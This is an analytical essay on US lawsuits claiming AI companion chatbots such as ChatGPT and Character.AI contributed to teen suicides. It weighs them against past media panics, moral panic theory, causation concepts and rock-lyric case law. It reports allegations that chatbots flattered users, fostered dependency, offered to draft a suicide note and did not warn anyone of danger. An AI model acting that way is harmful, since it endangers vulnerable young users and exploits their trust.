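# Chatbot harm or moral panic? How to judge claims that AI companions cause deaths among the young

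## The chatbot lawsuits and the objection that this has happened before

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over suicides, self-harm and delusional episodes that followed long conversations with the chatbots. Several of the dead were teenagers. In 2026, state governments sued as well. Critics of the suits answer that earlier generations blamed rock lyrics, role-playing games and violent video games for young people's deaths in much the same way, and that courts and later research mostly rejected those claims. Some critics call the current reaction a moral panic, meaning a surge of public alarm about a group, practice or medium that is out of proportion to the harm it does.

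A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds an ongoing personal conversation as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Character.AI clearly fits, since its users pick or build a character and talk to it. ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, but the families' lawyers treat it as a companion because of how it allegedly wrote to people who confided in it. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that sides with the families, ChatGPT called one user "brodie" and offered itself to another, the teenager Amaurie Lacey, as "someone in your corner". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that state attorneys general similarly cite the models' mimicry of emotion and their sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user) as evidence that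 OpenAI set out to build dependency. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl extend the idea to search engines, invoking California's Companion Chatbot Law against AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search page that she allegedly came across on a school laptop.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic role-play with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and its backer Google that October for wrongful death and product liability, as ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports.

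Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the press reports gathered in *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), they alleged that over a few months ChatGPT went from a homework aid to a "suicide coach".

The litigation has grown quickly. In November 2025 the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 13 product-liability suits against AI companies, eight of them against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that seven of those eight were filed together that month, four of them over suicides. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the group had reached 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI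 on 14 October, following Florida in June. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection that same week, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Days later, Garcia dropped her suit under a settlement. Moen's review of the dockets up to 25 October, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), found no ruling that held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

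### The argument from earlier panics

The strongest form of the objection is that new media have repeatedly been accused of killing or corrupting the young, and the accusations have mostly failed when judges and researchers looked closely. On this view, the accusations keep recurring because suicide has many causes, bereaved parents look for one they can name, and a new technology that their child used in private is an obvious candidate. A new accusation should therefore start with low odds of being true, and a grieving family's account and a few lines from a chat log (the stored, time-stamped record of what user and chatbot wrote) should not raise those odds much.

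Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, which C C (2025) excerpted on the forum Sci Village in September 2025, gives the fullest list of precedents. In 1985 the parents of John McCollum, aged 19, sued Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution". In 1990 Judas Priest faced a claim that subliminal messages had led one young man to kill himself and another to try. In 2002 the makers of the online role-playing game *EverQuest* faced a claim over the death of a 21-year-old man, and in 2021 a father sued Netflix over the series *13 Reasons Why*. Character.AI's lawyers compared Garcia's suit to the Osbourne case when they asked the Florida court to dismiss it.

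The essayist writes that these cases generally failed because courts treated songs, shows and games as speech that the First Amendment protects, and because plaintiffs struggled to prove that the work had caused the death. A judge who dismisses a claim on First Amendment grounds has not decided whether the song did harm, so only the failures of proof give the critics evidence that the accusers had the facts wrong.

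The essayist also thinks that people are misreading the Setzer chat log, as they once misread Osbourne's lyrics. News reports quoted one line of the chatbot's reply as encouragement to die, but the rest of the reply urged the boy not to consider it. A later exchange about "coming home" may have been part of the fantasy story that he and the chatbot had been writing. This is a fair reading of those passages, and the line the reporters quoted is ambiguous at worst. But that reading does not answer the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note for their son, which is based on a different product's chat log.

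Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, four legal scholars writing in Techdirt's *Human Problems*, trace the history of blaming new media from the printing press to social media, and call AI the latest scapegoat. Their main argument is that public health researchers attribute suicide, the second leading cause of death among American youth and young adults, to a combination of personal, family and social conditions. They note that Setzer showed signs of anxiety and depression, had withdrawn from teachers and classmates, and was badly short of sleep. They add that parents can sue a company but cannot fix underfunded school counselling or scarce mental health care.

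The four scholars conclude from this that "technology doesn't cause suicide", which goes further than their argument supports, because technology could be one of a suicide's many causes. Some of the conditions on their list could also be effects of using a chatbot. Garcia says her son began using Character.AI and withdrew from family and sport in the same year, 2023. His unhappiness may have led him to the chatbot, the chatbot may have deepened his unhappiness, or both.

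Critics of the lawsuits find another precedent in the history of research. According to the Freethink essayist, weak early studies in past panics seemed to confirm the fear, legislators acted on those studies, and better research later found little to support it. The essayist's main example is violent video games. The other is social media, on which the essayist is more confident than the scholars in Techdirt, who accept that heavy use goes along with suicidal thoughts and say only that research has not established a direct causal link. The essayist proposes agreeing in advance on what evidence would count for or against chatbots. The essayist also accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, which critics of the suits do not always acknowledge.

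*The case for treating adults as adults*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, recalls Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which brought hundreds of complaints to the federal regulator but no formal penalty for anyone. FIRE argues that courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effect of their words on people who choose to listen. It warns that if the suits succeed, chatbot makers will have to treat every adult as if on suicide watch. FIRE is writing about adults, though. Its appeal to their judgment has little force for a child of 13 or 14, but its point about protected speech also applies to the teenage cases.

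### The reply that a chatbot is a product that answers

The families' side replies that a chatbot differs from a record in the ways that matter. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several of the families, argues in Tech Justice Law (2026) that OpenAI's models keep people talking by "seizing on individual vulnerabilities". Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, quoted by Focal News, blames "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. On this view, the families are suing over how a company built its chatbot, and the chatbot's words are evidence of the defect.

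Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* jokingly contrasts AI with Osbourne's records. To receive a hidden command from a rock star, a child of the 1980s had to learn which song supposedly contained it, buy the album and turn the record backward by hand, whereas the column calls AI a factory of "custom manias". The customization is a serious difference. Osbourne fixed his lyrics before McCollum heard them, and every buyer got the same ones. A chatbot generates each reply in response to what one person has just typed, for as long as that person keeps typing, and its maker can change how it responds when the conversation turns to death.

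Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025, and the advocates took it as support. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* stressed that AI systems can count as products and that their design can be tied to real harm. But the judge only allowed the claims to proceed to the gathering of evidence, which, as Moen observes, is a long way from finding them true. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules for defective products.

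Because a chatbot replies, it could do harm in a way that a song could not. Its replies can also help. The Daenerys chatbot pleaded with Setzer at one point, and the scholars in Techdirt, citing Garcia's own complaint, report that the system promptly halted earlier exchanges about suicide. The fact that a chatbot replies therefore doesn't establish whether it pushes people toward harm or away from it, or how strongly.

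### Four meanings of "cause"

People use "cause" to mean several things in this dispute, and a small accident can show the differences. A customer in a café orders a decaffeinated coffee one evening, and the barista makes a regular one by mistake. The customer lies awake most of the night and hits a gatepost while driving to work the next morning.

General causation concerns whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm in anyone. For example, researchers can test whether caffeine in the evening keeps people awake by giving some volunteers regular coffee and others decaf, without studying this customer. For chatbots, the question is whether conversations with them can cause anyone to die by suicide, and the Freethink essayist is right that a lawsuit is a poor way to answer it.

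Specific causation concerns whether the exposure caused the harm in a particular person. If the customer also has a newborn in the next room, either the caffeine or the baby could have ruined the night's sleep, and the laboratory result can't show which did. Lawyers often argue specific causation by ruling out other causes. In the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, Tech Justice Law emphasises that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This approach works only if other evidence has already established general causation and the list of alternative causes is complete. With teenagers the list is often incomplete, because neither parents nor police know everything that troubles them.

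Lawyers use a version called cause in fact, which concerns the defendant's conduct. Conduct is a cause in fact if the harm would not have happened without it, or if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. If the baby cried until five, the customer probably would not have slept even if the barista had made the right drink, so the café's mistake fails the first test. A court might still ask whether the caffeine was a substantial factor in such a bad night. For Setzer, the comparison is with a Character.AI that had, for example, checked his age or alerted an adult, rather than with a world without chatbots, because no one accuses the company of negligence merely for existing.

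Proximate cause is a cause close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach responsibility to it. Even if the coffee spoiled the customer's night and each later event led to the next, a court will at some point stop holding the café liable, whether for the gatepost or for the job lost while the car was in the garage, partly because the customer chose to drive while exhausted. The scholars in Techdirt accept that a chatbot might sometimes pass the "but for" test of cause in fact, but they expect most claims to fail on proximate cause because so much else lies between a company's conduct and a suicide. The forecast in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) is more cautious, saying that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and on the facts of each case. That seems the safer prediction, because several of the users in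 these suits allegedly told the chatbot they were in danger, whereas Osbourne could not have known that McCollum was.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about these cases tend to confuse whether the alarm is excessive, whether the chatbot contributed to a particular death, and whether its maker should pay damages. The alarm could be excessive even if a chatbot did contribute to one death, and a court could find that it contributed and still not order the company to pay.

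The answers can differ for chatbots too. If chatbots had contributed to twenty deaths among tens of millions of users, and parents everywhere came to regard any conversation with one as a mortal danger, the alarm would be excessive even though all twenty families were right about their own child. If instead good studies found a marked rise in risk among depressed teenagers, the alarm would be justified, but some of the teenagers whose parents sued might have died even if they had never used a chatbot. Earlier panics are mainly relevant to judging the alarm. They are a reason to expect exaggeration and to begin any single case with some doubt, but they provide no information about what happened to Adam Raine.

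Whether a company pays depends on more than whether its chatbot contributed to a death. A judge may accept that the chatbot contributed and still find that the First Amendment protects its words or that the link is too remote. A company may also pay without any finding that it contributed, as Character.AI did when it settled with Garcia. The Freethink essayist doubts that the chatbot encouraged Setzer but thinks a lawyer could argue that its failure to warn anyone he was in danger was negligent. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and a state might win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

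## How a moral panic forms, and what the theory cannot decide

Critics who call the reaction to chatbots a moral panic are using a term from the sociology of crime. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made it famous in a study of British teenagers who fought at seaside resorts in the 1960s, and other researchers have since applied it to drugs, street robbery, child abuse and violent films. The theory explains quite well how alarm spreads, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the thing people fear does any harm.

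### Cohen's stages

Easter 1964 was cold and wet in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. Bored teenagers, many from London, scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) compares such coverage with local newspapers, interviews and Cohen's own observations at the resorts, and uses the comparison to develop a general account of how panics develop. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides that account into six stages.

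A panic begins when people see a condition, an event or a group as a threat to society's values. In 1964 the group was the Mods and Rockers, followers of two rival youth styles. In the second stage the mass media give the threat a simple, stereotyped form. Reports turned one overturned boat into "boats" and said that all the dance halls near the seafront had been smashed in a town that had only one. Local papers described Brighton's beaches as deserted while elderly visitors fled screaming teenagers, but bad weather had emptied the beaches. A boy in Margate told magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and newspapers kept repeating this as proof of how rich these youths were, although he had no bank account. Four years later someone at a magistrates' conference told Cohen the story.

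Editors, clergy and politicians then take up the cause, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. In the fifth stage the authorities find ways to cope, usually by turning to existing methods. Critcher notes that after the seaside fights Parliament toughened a drugs bill and passed a law on criminal damage. Finally the condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and more visible.

Cohen called the villains of such episodes folk devils, and he thought the reaction could help create them. At Clacton, the older quarrel was between Londoners and local youths, and the publicity helped harden the division into Mods and Rockers. In an introduction thirty years later, Cohen described this part of the book as its weakest link, because it relied on a crude idea of how the media affect behaviour. He also insisted that calling something a moral panic does not mean it never happened or that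 people imagined it.

### Five criteria

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered a checklist in 1994 in place of Cohen's sequence. As Critcher summarises it, an episode is a moral panic if it has five features:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about what some group does, and opinion polls, news coverage or lobbying reflect the worry.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
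- **Consensus:** society, or at least a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportionality:** the worry exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the alarm flares up suddenly and subsides as fast.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the concept of moral panic rests on the fourth criterion, disproportion. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that people in a panic treat the offending conduct as a symptom of a wider decline and keep saying "it's not just this".

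### Why research starts again with each new medium

The psychologist Amy Orben was finishing a doctorate on social media when she came across a 1941 article in *The Journal of Pediatrics* about children and radio. Its author, the doctor Mary Preston, wrote that the average young "radio addict" listened to crime dramas from four in the afternoon until bedtime, and concluded that more than half of children were addicted. As Jason Feifer tells the story in Future (2022), Orben felt she had been having the same conversation for three years. She later described a repeating pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), named after the Greek king condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

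Feifer describes the cycle in four steps. First, a new technology changes how children or other vulnerable people behave, and adults connect the change with a worry they already have. Second, politicians take an interest, partly because a gadget is easier to blame than inequality or their own policies. Third, they want answers soon, and grants follow their interest, so scientists take up the subject with studies they can finish quickly. Fourth, journalists report the results and politicians act on them while the evidence is still poor, and the cycle starts again when another technology arrives.

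Orben attributes the repetition to psychologists' lack of a theoretical baseline, meaning a shared account of which features of a technology affect children and how. Without one, researchers cannot use findings about radio serials to predict the effects of television, violent video games or smartphones. They start again with each technology, which delays the policies that depend on their work. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) want to avoid this with chatbots. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, they urge researchers to correct the known faults of social media studies before the coming wave of work on AI and children.

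Unfamiliarity seems to drive part of the worry in the first step. A 2023 study, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe it corrupts the young. This is some reason to discount the fears of adults who have never used a companion chatbot, but experienced users may be wrong too, since people also get used to things that harm them.

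### The comic-book scare

American comics went through most of this in the early 1950s. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who ran a clinic in Harlem, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime and horror comics were an important contributing cause of juvenile delinquency. He supported the claim with case after case of disturbed young readers, many from his own practice. He testified to a Senate subcommittee that spring, and by the end of the year the publishers had adopted a code that banned much of what he objected to.

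Wertham's papers opened to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library and information science, compared them with his book and reported in 2012 that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence and invented some of it. He had merged two young men into one patient. He had also linked a 13-year-old girl's troubles to comics but left out that she had run away from home and belonged to a gang.

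Tilley's discovery, made 58 years after Wertham's book, discredits his evidence but doesn't prove that comics were harmless, which would take a study of readers. Wertham could alter his cases because he alone held the notes. In the chatbot suits, the company normally holds the chat log, and each side can check the other's quotations against it. A lawyer or reporter can still choose a misleading extract, as may have happened with the line from Sewell Setzer's log that news reports quoted.

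### The chatbot alarm against the five criteria

Families, lawyers and officials are clearly concerned, as the growing number of lawsuits shows. Opinion polls would be a better guide to how concerned the general public is.

There is hostility too, but its target is unusually powerful. Cohen writes that a successful panic needs an enemy with little power and preferably no voice in the media. He illustrates this with the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a gang of white youths killed in London in 1993. A public inquiry condemned the police for institutional racism, and many of the ingredients of a panic were present. But conservative newspapers defended the police, who also had ample means of defending themselves, and no full panic followed. OpenAI and Google are closer in power to the London police than to the teenagers on scooters who were the folk devils of 1964. In the chatbot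 story, young people are the victims.

Consensus is doubtful, because the free-speech group FIRE, the four legal scholars in Techdirt and the essayist in Freethink have all publicly attacked the suits. Garland thinks that such open disagreement has become normal, and that many would-be panics now turn into culture wars between groups of similar strength. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) argues, by contrast, that digital platforms make societies more prone to panic by spreading anxiety and division. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require agreement only within a sizeable part of society, and the alarm might meet this lenient standard for consensus.

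The alarm has not yet shown volatility. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and more than two years later the alarm is still growing. Its persistence may be a poor test, because lawsuits move slowly and each hearing makes news, and the alarm could still fade. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) points out that portable cameras once set off a panic about privacy, which subsided as people got used to them, and suggests that some current worries about AI may go the same way. But a fear can fade either because it was mistaken or because people stopped noticing the harm.

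That leaves disproportionality, which nobody can yet judge. The number of lawsuits depends on publicity and lawyers' willingness to take cases as well as on what chatbots do. Critics can point to exaggerated news stories, some of which resemble the coverage of Clacton, but those exaggerations don't show how many people chatbots have hurt.

### Out of proportion to what?

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues described the British alarm about mugging in 1972 and 1973 as a moral panic. According to the teaching site Sociology Twynham (2014), they relied on figures for the nearest legal category, assault with intent to rob, which rose by an average of 33.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1965 but only 14 percent a year from 1965 to 1972. Because the crime was growing more slowly than before, they concluded that its growth could not explain the outcry.

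In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986, reprinted 1995), Waddington argued that Hall and colleagues' argument was seriously flawed because robberies were still increasing and they had not said what a proportionate response would have been. The arithmetic supports him, since an increase of 14 percent a year over seven years multiplies the number of offences by about two and a half. Someone could use the same table to call the public hysterical, by looking at the growth rate, or observant, by looking at the number of victims.

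His objection is a bigger problem for the chatbot debate, which doesn't even have an agreed table of figures. To say that alarm exceeds harm, a critic needs a measure of the harm that doesn't depend on the alarm. A critic who then offers "it's a moral panic" as a reason to believe that chatbots do not contribute to suicides is arguing in a circle, because the label is justified only if the harm is already known to be small.

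Cohen replied that people can often check proportion with very simple methods. In his made-up example, about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, so a newspaper that says they are flooding the country is exaggerating. He conceded that no statistic captures the symbolic weight of an event, and that critics were right to see a tension between demanding an objective measure and admitting that people construct it. Garland separates the two problems. Researchers can measure how often something happens and roughly how dangerous it is, but people will go on disagreeing about how morally serious a given harm is. Critcher defends the theory more modestly, as a way to begin an inquiry that needs further evidence to complete. Some critics would go further than Waddington and drop the concept. Cornwell and Linders, who studied the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s, judged the concept almost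 useless for analysis, while Goode (2008) used the same drug scare to defend it.

Cohen's reply works when the exaggerated claim is a number that somebody can count. But with chatbots, the number in dispute is how many users died who would have lived without the chatbot, and no register of deaths contains it.

Garland reports another defence: the criminologist Jock Young suggested that analysts of panics see the reaction as proportionate to people's underlying anxieties. This may well be true of parents whose teenager is absorbed in a phone. If so, the theory explains why the parents are frightened without settling whether their fear is justified. Garland also reports the sociologist Paul Rock's warning that analysts seldom produce evidence that the underlying anxieties exist.

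### Panics about real dangers

A panic can also form around a real event and a false explanation for it, as in Cohen's account of the James Bulger case. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered Bulger, a toddler. The trial judge said he suspected violent films might be part of the explanation, and newspapers focused on *Child's Play 3*, supposedly the last video that one boy's father had rented. *The Sun* staged a burning of horror videos. Months later a senior police officer revealed that checks on the homes and the rental records had found no sign that the boys had seen that film or anything like it.

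The chatbot cases differ from the Bulger case because the families suing can produce logs of long conversations, whereas the supposed exposure to the video never took place. Exposure is necessary to show that a chatbot caused a death, but it is not sufficient.

Sceptics are sometimes wrong. Garland recalls Philip Jenkins, a historian who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to write a book debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet. His earlier successes at spotting false alarms made it reasonable to expect another, but after looking into it he concluded in 2001 that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it.

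### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed harm

Someone who must decide before the evidence is in can raise a false alarm, by acting against a harm that isn't there, or miss a real harm, by not acting while people get hurt. Critics of the lawsuits usually warn about false alarms and the families about missed harms, and there are past examples of both.

False alarms can ruin lives. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a belief spread in America and Britain that secret Satanic cults were abusing children. It appears to have been pure delusion, yet Garland noted in 2008 that people were still in prison because of it. A false alarm about chatbots would do milder harm, but to many more people. Some lonely users would lose conversations that help them, adults would come under the kind of suicide watch that FIRE warns about, and officials could neglect school counselling, which the scholars in Techdirt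 say is underfunded.

Missed harms tend to provoke less public outcry than panics, and it may be a long time before anyone counts the victims. Cohen describes British children's homes where residents complained of abuse for years, and officials responded with disbelief and cover-ups. He came to think of denial as the counterpart of panic, and Garland places the two at opposite ends of a single scale of social reactions.

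How sure one should be before acting depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the loss from a precaution that proves needless, and L the net loss from going without it if the harm is real. Acting is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L). If missing the harm would be nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, a probability above one in ten is enough to justify acting.

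The threshold therefore varies with the measure. Showing a crisis line's number to a distressed user has few drawbacks, so weak evidence can justify it. Keeping every teenager off companion chatbots has much greater drawbacks and needs better evidence. A civil court that awards damages generally asks whether the claim is more likely true than not, whatever the balance of benefits and drawbacks. On present evidence, someone could consistently support showing the number but oppose both the ban and an award of damages. But p and L are both unknown, and people who already distrust the companies, or the lawyers, will choose values that suit them.

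### Why the evidence arrives late, and two researchers' remedy

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". Orben and Matias (2025) begin *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with that finding because the coroner had reached a conclusion about specific causation (what happened to one girl) while scientists were still debating general causation (whether online platforms harm anyone). According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, her father had spent years trying to get the technology companies to release data about her last months.

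Amy Orben, who described the cycle of panics, is known for scepticism about technology scares. But she and her co-author J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and the public at Cornell University, argue that slow science lets companies escape responsibility, the University of Cambridge reports. Firms release products to millions of people and leave the safety research largely to universities and charities, which have little money and limited access to the data. Good causal evidence then comes late or never. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that products change weekly or daily and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

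Chatbots also adapt to each user, and Consumer Reports points out that laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms to small groups when a product treats each person differently. If a chatbot comforted most users and worsened the despair of a few, a survey could report an average effect close to zero. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025) observe that reviewers often cite small or null results from randomized trials of social media as a sign that the concerns are overstated. Such a result is good evidence against a large effect on the typical participant during the trial, but much weaker evidence against a rare effect on vulnerable people over months.

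Orben and Matias propose several ways for scientists and policymakers to "better manage the risk of being wrong". The public would report suspected harms to a registry, as drivers already report vehicle crashes, and officials would add any technology involved to existing records, such as those of deaths. Researchers would test safer designs while still gathering evidence of harm, instead of having to prove the harm first, as they often do now. Under what they call minimum viable evidence, a panel of experts, affected people or members of the public would set how much proof is needed before such tests begin. The panel would require less proof if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety testing. An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, following a practice in the chemical industry. Consumer Reports describes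 a related "Bad if true" list of serious but unconfirmed harms, which would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in.

The plan for early testing is the most persuasive of these because it could reduce the harm from both errors. If a company randomly gave some users a version that ended role-play when talk turned to suicide, researchers could learn whether the change helped without waiting years for agreement about the original version. Suicides are too rare for most such trials to measure, so researchers would have to track something more common, such as distress or whether users sought help.

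The case for a registry is more mixed. It would have given Molly Russell's father somewhere to take his concerns, and it might reveal a pattern that no single family could see. But people report more when they learn from the news what to look for, which is how alarm kept growing at Clacton. A list of deaths, like the one campaigners against Dungeons & Dragons had in the 1980s, also doesn't give a rate of harm. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many people use the product and how many of them would have died anyway.

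## Rock lyrics and the legal tests for blaming speech for a suicide

Parents who blamed rock music for their sons' deaths in the 1980s had no registry to report to, so they went to court. Families in California and Georgia sued Ozzy Osbourne, and others in Nevada sued the heavy metal band Judas Priest. They lost, which is why critics of the chatbot suits cite these cases as precedents. But anyone who sues a speaker over a suicide has to pass several legal tests, and only some concern whether the words had any effect.

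### The tests in order

The families brought several kinds of claim, including incitement, product liability and negligence. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and it is the best place to start because it has separate tests. According to an article from the UNC School of Government, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was an actual loss. When a family blames a song for a suicide, duty and causation are the hard parts to prove.

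A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, but it is much less obvious whether a musician owes one to a listener. A judge decides that question because duty is a question of law, as the New Hampshire Supreme Court noted in *Maloney v. Badman*, a 2007 suit over a suicide. If the judge finds no duty, the suit ends without a jury hearing what happened.

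In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988), the first of the Osbourne cases, the California Court of Appeal listed what a judge should weigh in that decision: how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, whether the defendant deserves moral blame, and how heavily a duty would burden the defendant and everyone else. A modest degree of foreseeability may be enough if a simple precaution would have prevented the harm, but the harm must have been highly foreseeable if preventing it would burden society heavily.

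The next test is cause in fact. If a troubled teenager killed himself after playing an album for hours, the plaintiff must show that the teenager would probably have lived if he had never heard it, or that the album contributed substantially to his death even alongside his other troubles.

Families who could show this still faced a rule specific to suicide. Courts long treated suicide automatically as a superseding cause, a later act that cuts off an earlier party's responsibility. In *Mayer v. Town of Hampton*, the New Hampshire Supreme Court traced the rule back to an 1882 case against a railroad. The same court had stated the rule in *McLaughlin v. Sullivan* (1983), when it called suicide a "deliberate, intentional and intervening act" and held that a lawyer could not be liable for the suicide of a client she was defending against burglary charges. Under this rule, a family could lose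 even if everyone agreed that the defendant's conduct had led to the suicide.

Courts made two exceptions. One covers a defendant whose wrongful act caused a mental condition that led to an "uncontrollable impulse" to commit suicide or kept the person from understanding what they were doing. A law firm's article, *Does a Plaintiffs Suicide Bar His or Her Estate from Recovering Damages* (2024), quotes that wording from the lawyer's case. NCJRS, a US government library of criminal justice research, summarises a case in which a judge held a stepfather liable for his stepdaughter's suicide because the extreme mental suffering he caused her was a substantial contributing factor. The case showed that an uncontrollable impulse need not be sudden, so harm that builds up over a long time can qualify.

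The other exception covers defendants who have a specific duty to prevent suicide because of a special relationship with the person, as a jail has with a prisoner or a psychiatric hospital with a patient. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the organisation Odyssey House argued that, because it was not a prison, it owed no such duty to a person who had attempted suicide.

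The suicide rule is weakening, though many states still apply it. In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court, in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), allowed the families of four people to sue Amazon for selling those people a product they used to end their lives. A lower court had dismissed the claims because it considered suicide a superseding cause, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It also held that Amazon had a duty to use reasonable care in making such sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026).

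Amazon was a seller, but a defendant who is a speaker can also invoke the First Amendment, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff has passed every other test. The amendment applies to lawsuits for damages as well as to government bans, because the fear of a large award can silence a speaker as effectively as the fear of prosecution.

A few kinds of speech fall outside this protection, including obscenity, defamation and incitement. The US Supreme Court set the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Advocacy loses its protection only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The test is very hard to meet. In 1973 the Court sided with an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not addressing anyone in particular and was at most recommending something illegal at an indefinite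 future time.

### Ozzy Osbourne and "Suicide Solution"

John McCollum was 19, abused alcohol and had serious emotional problems. On the evening of 26 October 1984, he played two of Osbourne's albums over and over on the living room stereo. He then went to his bedroom and died by suicide while listening to a third album on headphones. His parents blamed the song "Suicide Solution", which he had played earlier in the living room.

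The parents alleged that the song preached suicide as the only way out. They pointed to a 28-second instrumental break containing words that were not printed on the album cover. The words went by at one and a half times the normal rate of speech, and a listener who concentrated could supposedly hear them urging him to act. The parents also alleged that Osbourne had become a cult figure to troubled adolescents, that he addressed the listener as "you", and that this created a "special relationship" with his fans. They said the record had created an "uncontrollable impulse" in their son. "Special relationship" and "uncontrollable impulse" match the exceptions to the suicide rule, and the parents' lawyers probably chose them for that reason.

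CBS, Osbourne's record company, answered that he was no more responsible for his listeners' responses than Shakespeare was for Hamlet's soliloquy (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The trial judge, worried about the "chilling effect" on speech, dismissed the suit, and the parents appealed.

No jury heard the case. The defendants argued that the parents had no legal claim even if all their allegations were true, so the appeal judges assumed the allegations were true and considered whether they supported a claim. Nobody presented evidence about John's state of mind that night or about how songs affect depressed listeners.

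The California Court of Appeal first applied the incitement test, substituting listeners' suicide for lawless action. Osbourne's music would lose its protection only if he had directed and intended it to cause listeners' imminent suicide, and if it was likely to do so. The judges found that neither condition was met. Even on the parents' reading, no lyric ordered anyone to do anything at a particular time, let alone immediately. Osbourne was free to express the view that suicide is an acceptable answer to an unendurable life, if that was the song's message, and the judges remarked that the idea has a long intellectual tradition. One listener's unreasonable reaction was not enough, because Osbourne had to have specifically intended the result.

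The judges added that no rational person would mistake song lyrics for literal commands. This is a sensible way to interpret a song, but it hardly answers the parents' complaint that Osbourne's audience included young people too unstable to make that distinction.

The court then held that the parents would have lost even without the First Amendment, because Osbourne and CBS owed their son no duty of care. It reasoned that restraining art was so great a burden that only a highly foreseeable harm could justify a duty, and Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier. The parents relied on a case in which a radio station was held liable for a death after its live contest sent teenagers racing across the city. The judges replied that the station had urged its listeners on in "real time", whereas Osbourne had no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". The gap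 of years also made it implausible that he meant anyone to act imminently, since he could not know who would play the record, when, or in what state of mind.

This part of the ruling helps chatbot makers least, because a chatbot interacts with a particular user in real time and its maker can't point to a gap of years between the words and the death. The part about artistic expression helps them more, if a court accepts that a chatbot's replies are speech.

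The parents' last argument relied on section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Families suing OpenAI also invoke this section. The judges followed an earlier decision in which the state's supreme court had read the section as covering direct participation in a specific suicide, such as supplying the means. The parents therefore had to show that the defendants specifically intended John's death and took a direct part in it. Selling records to the public did not meet that standard, even if the sellers knew that some fragile listeners might react badly.

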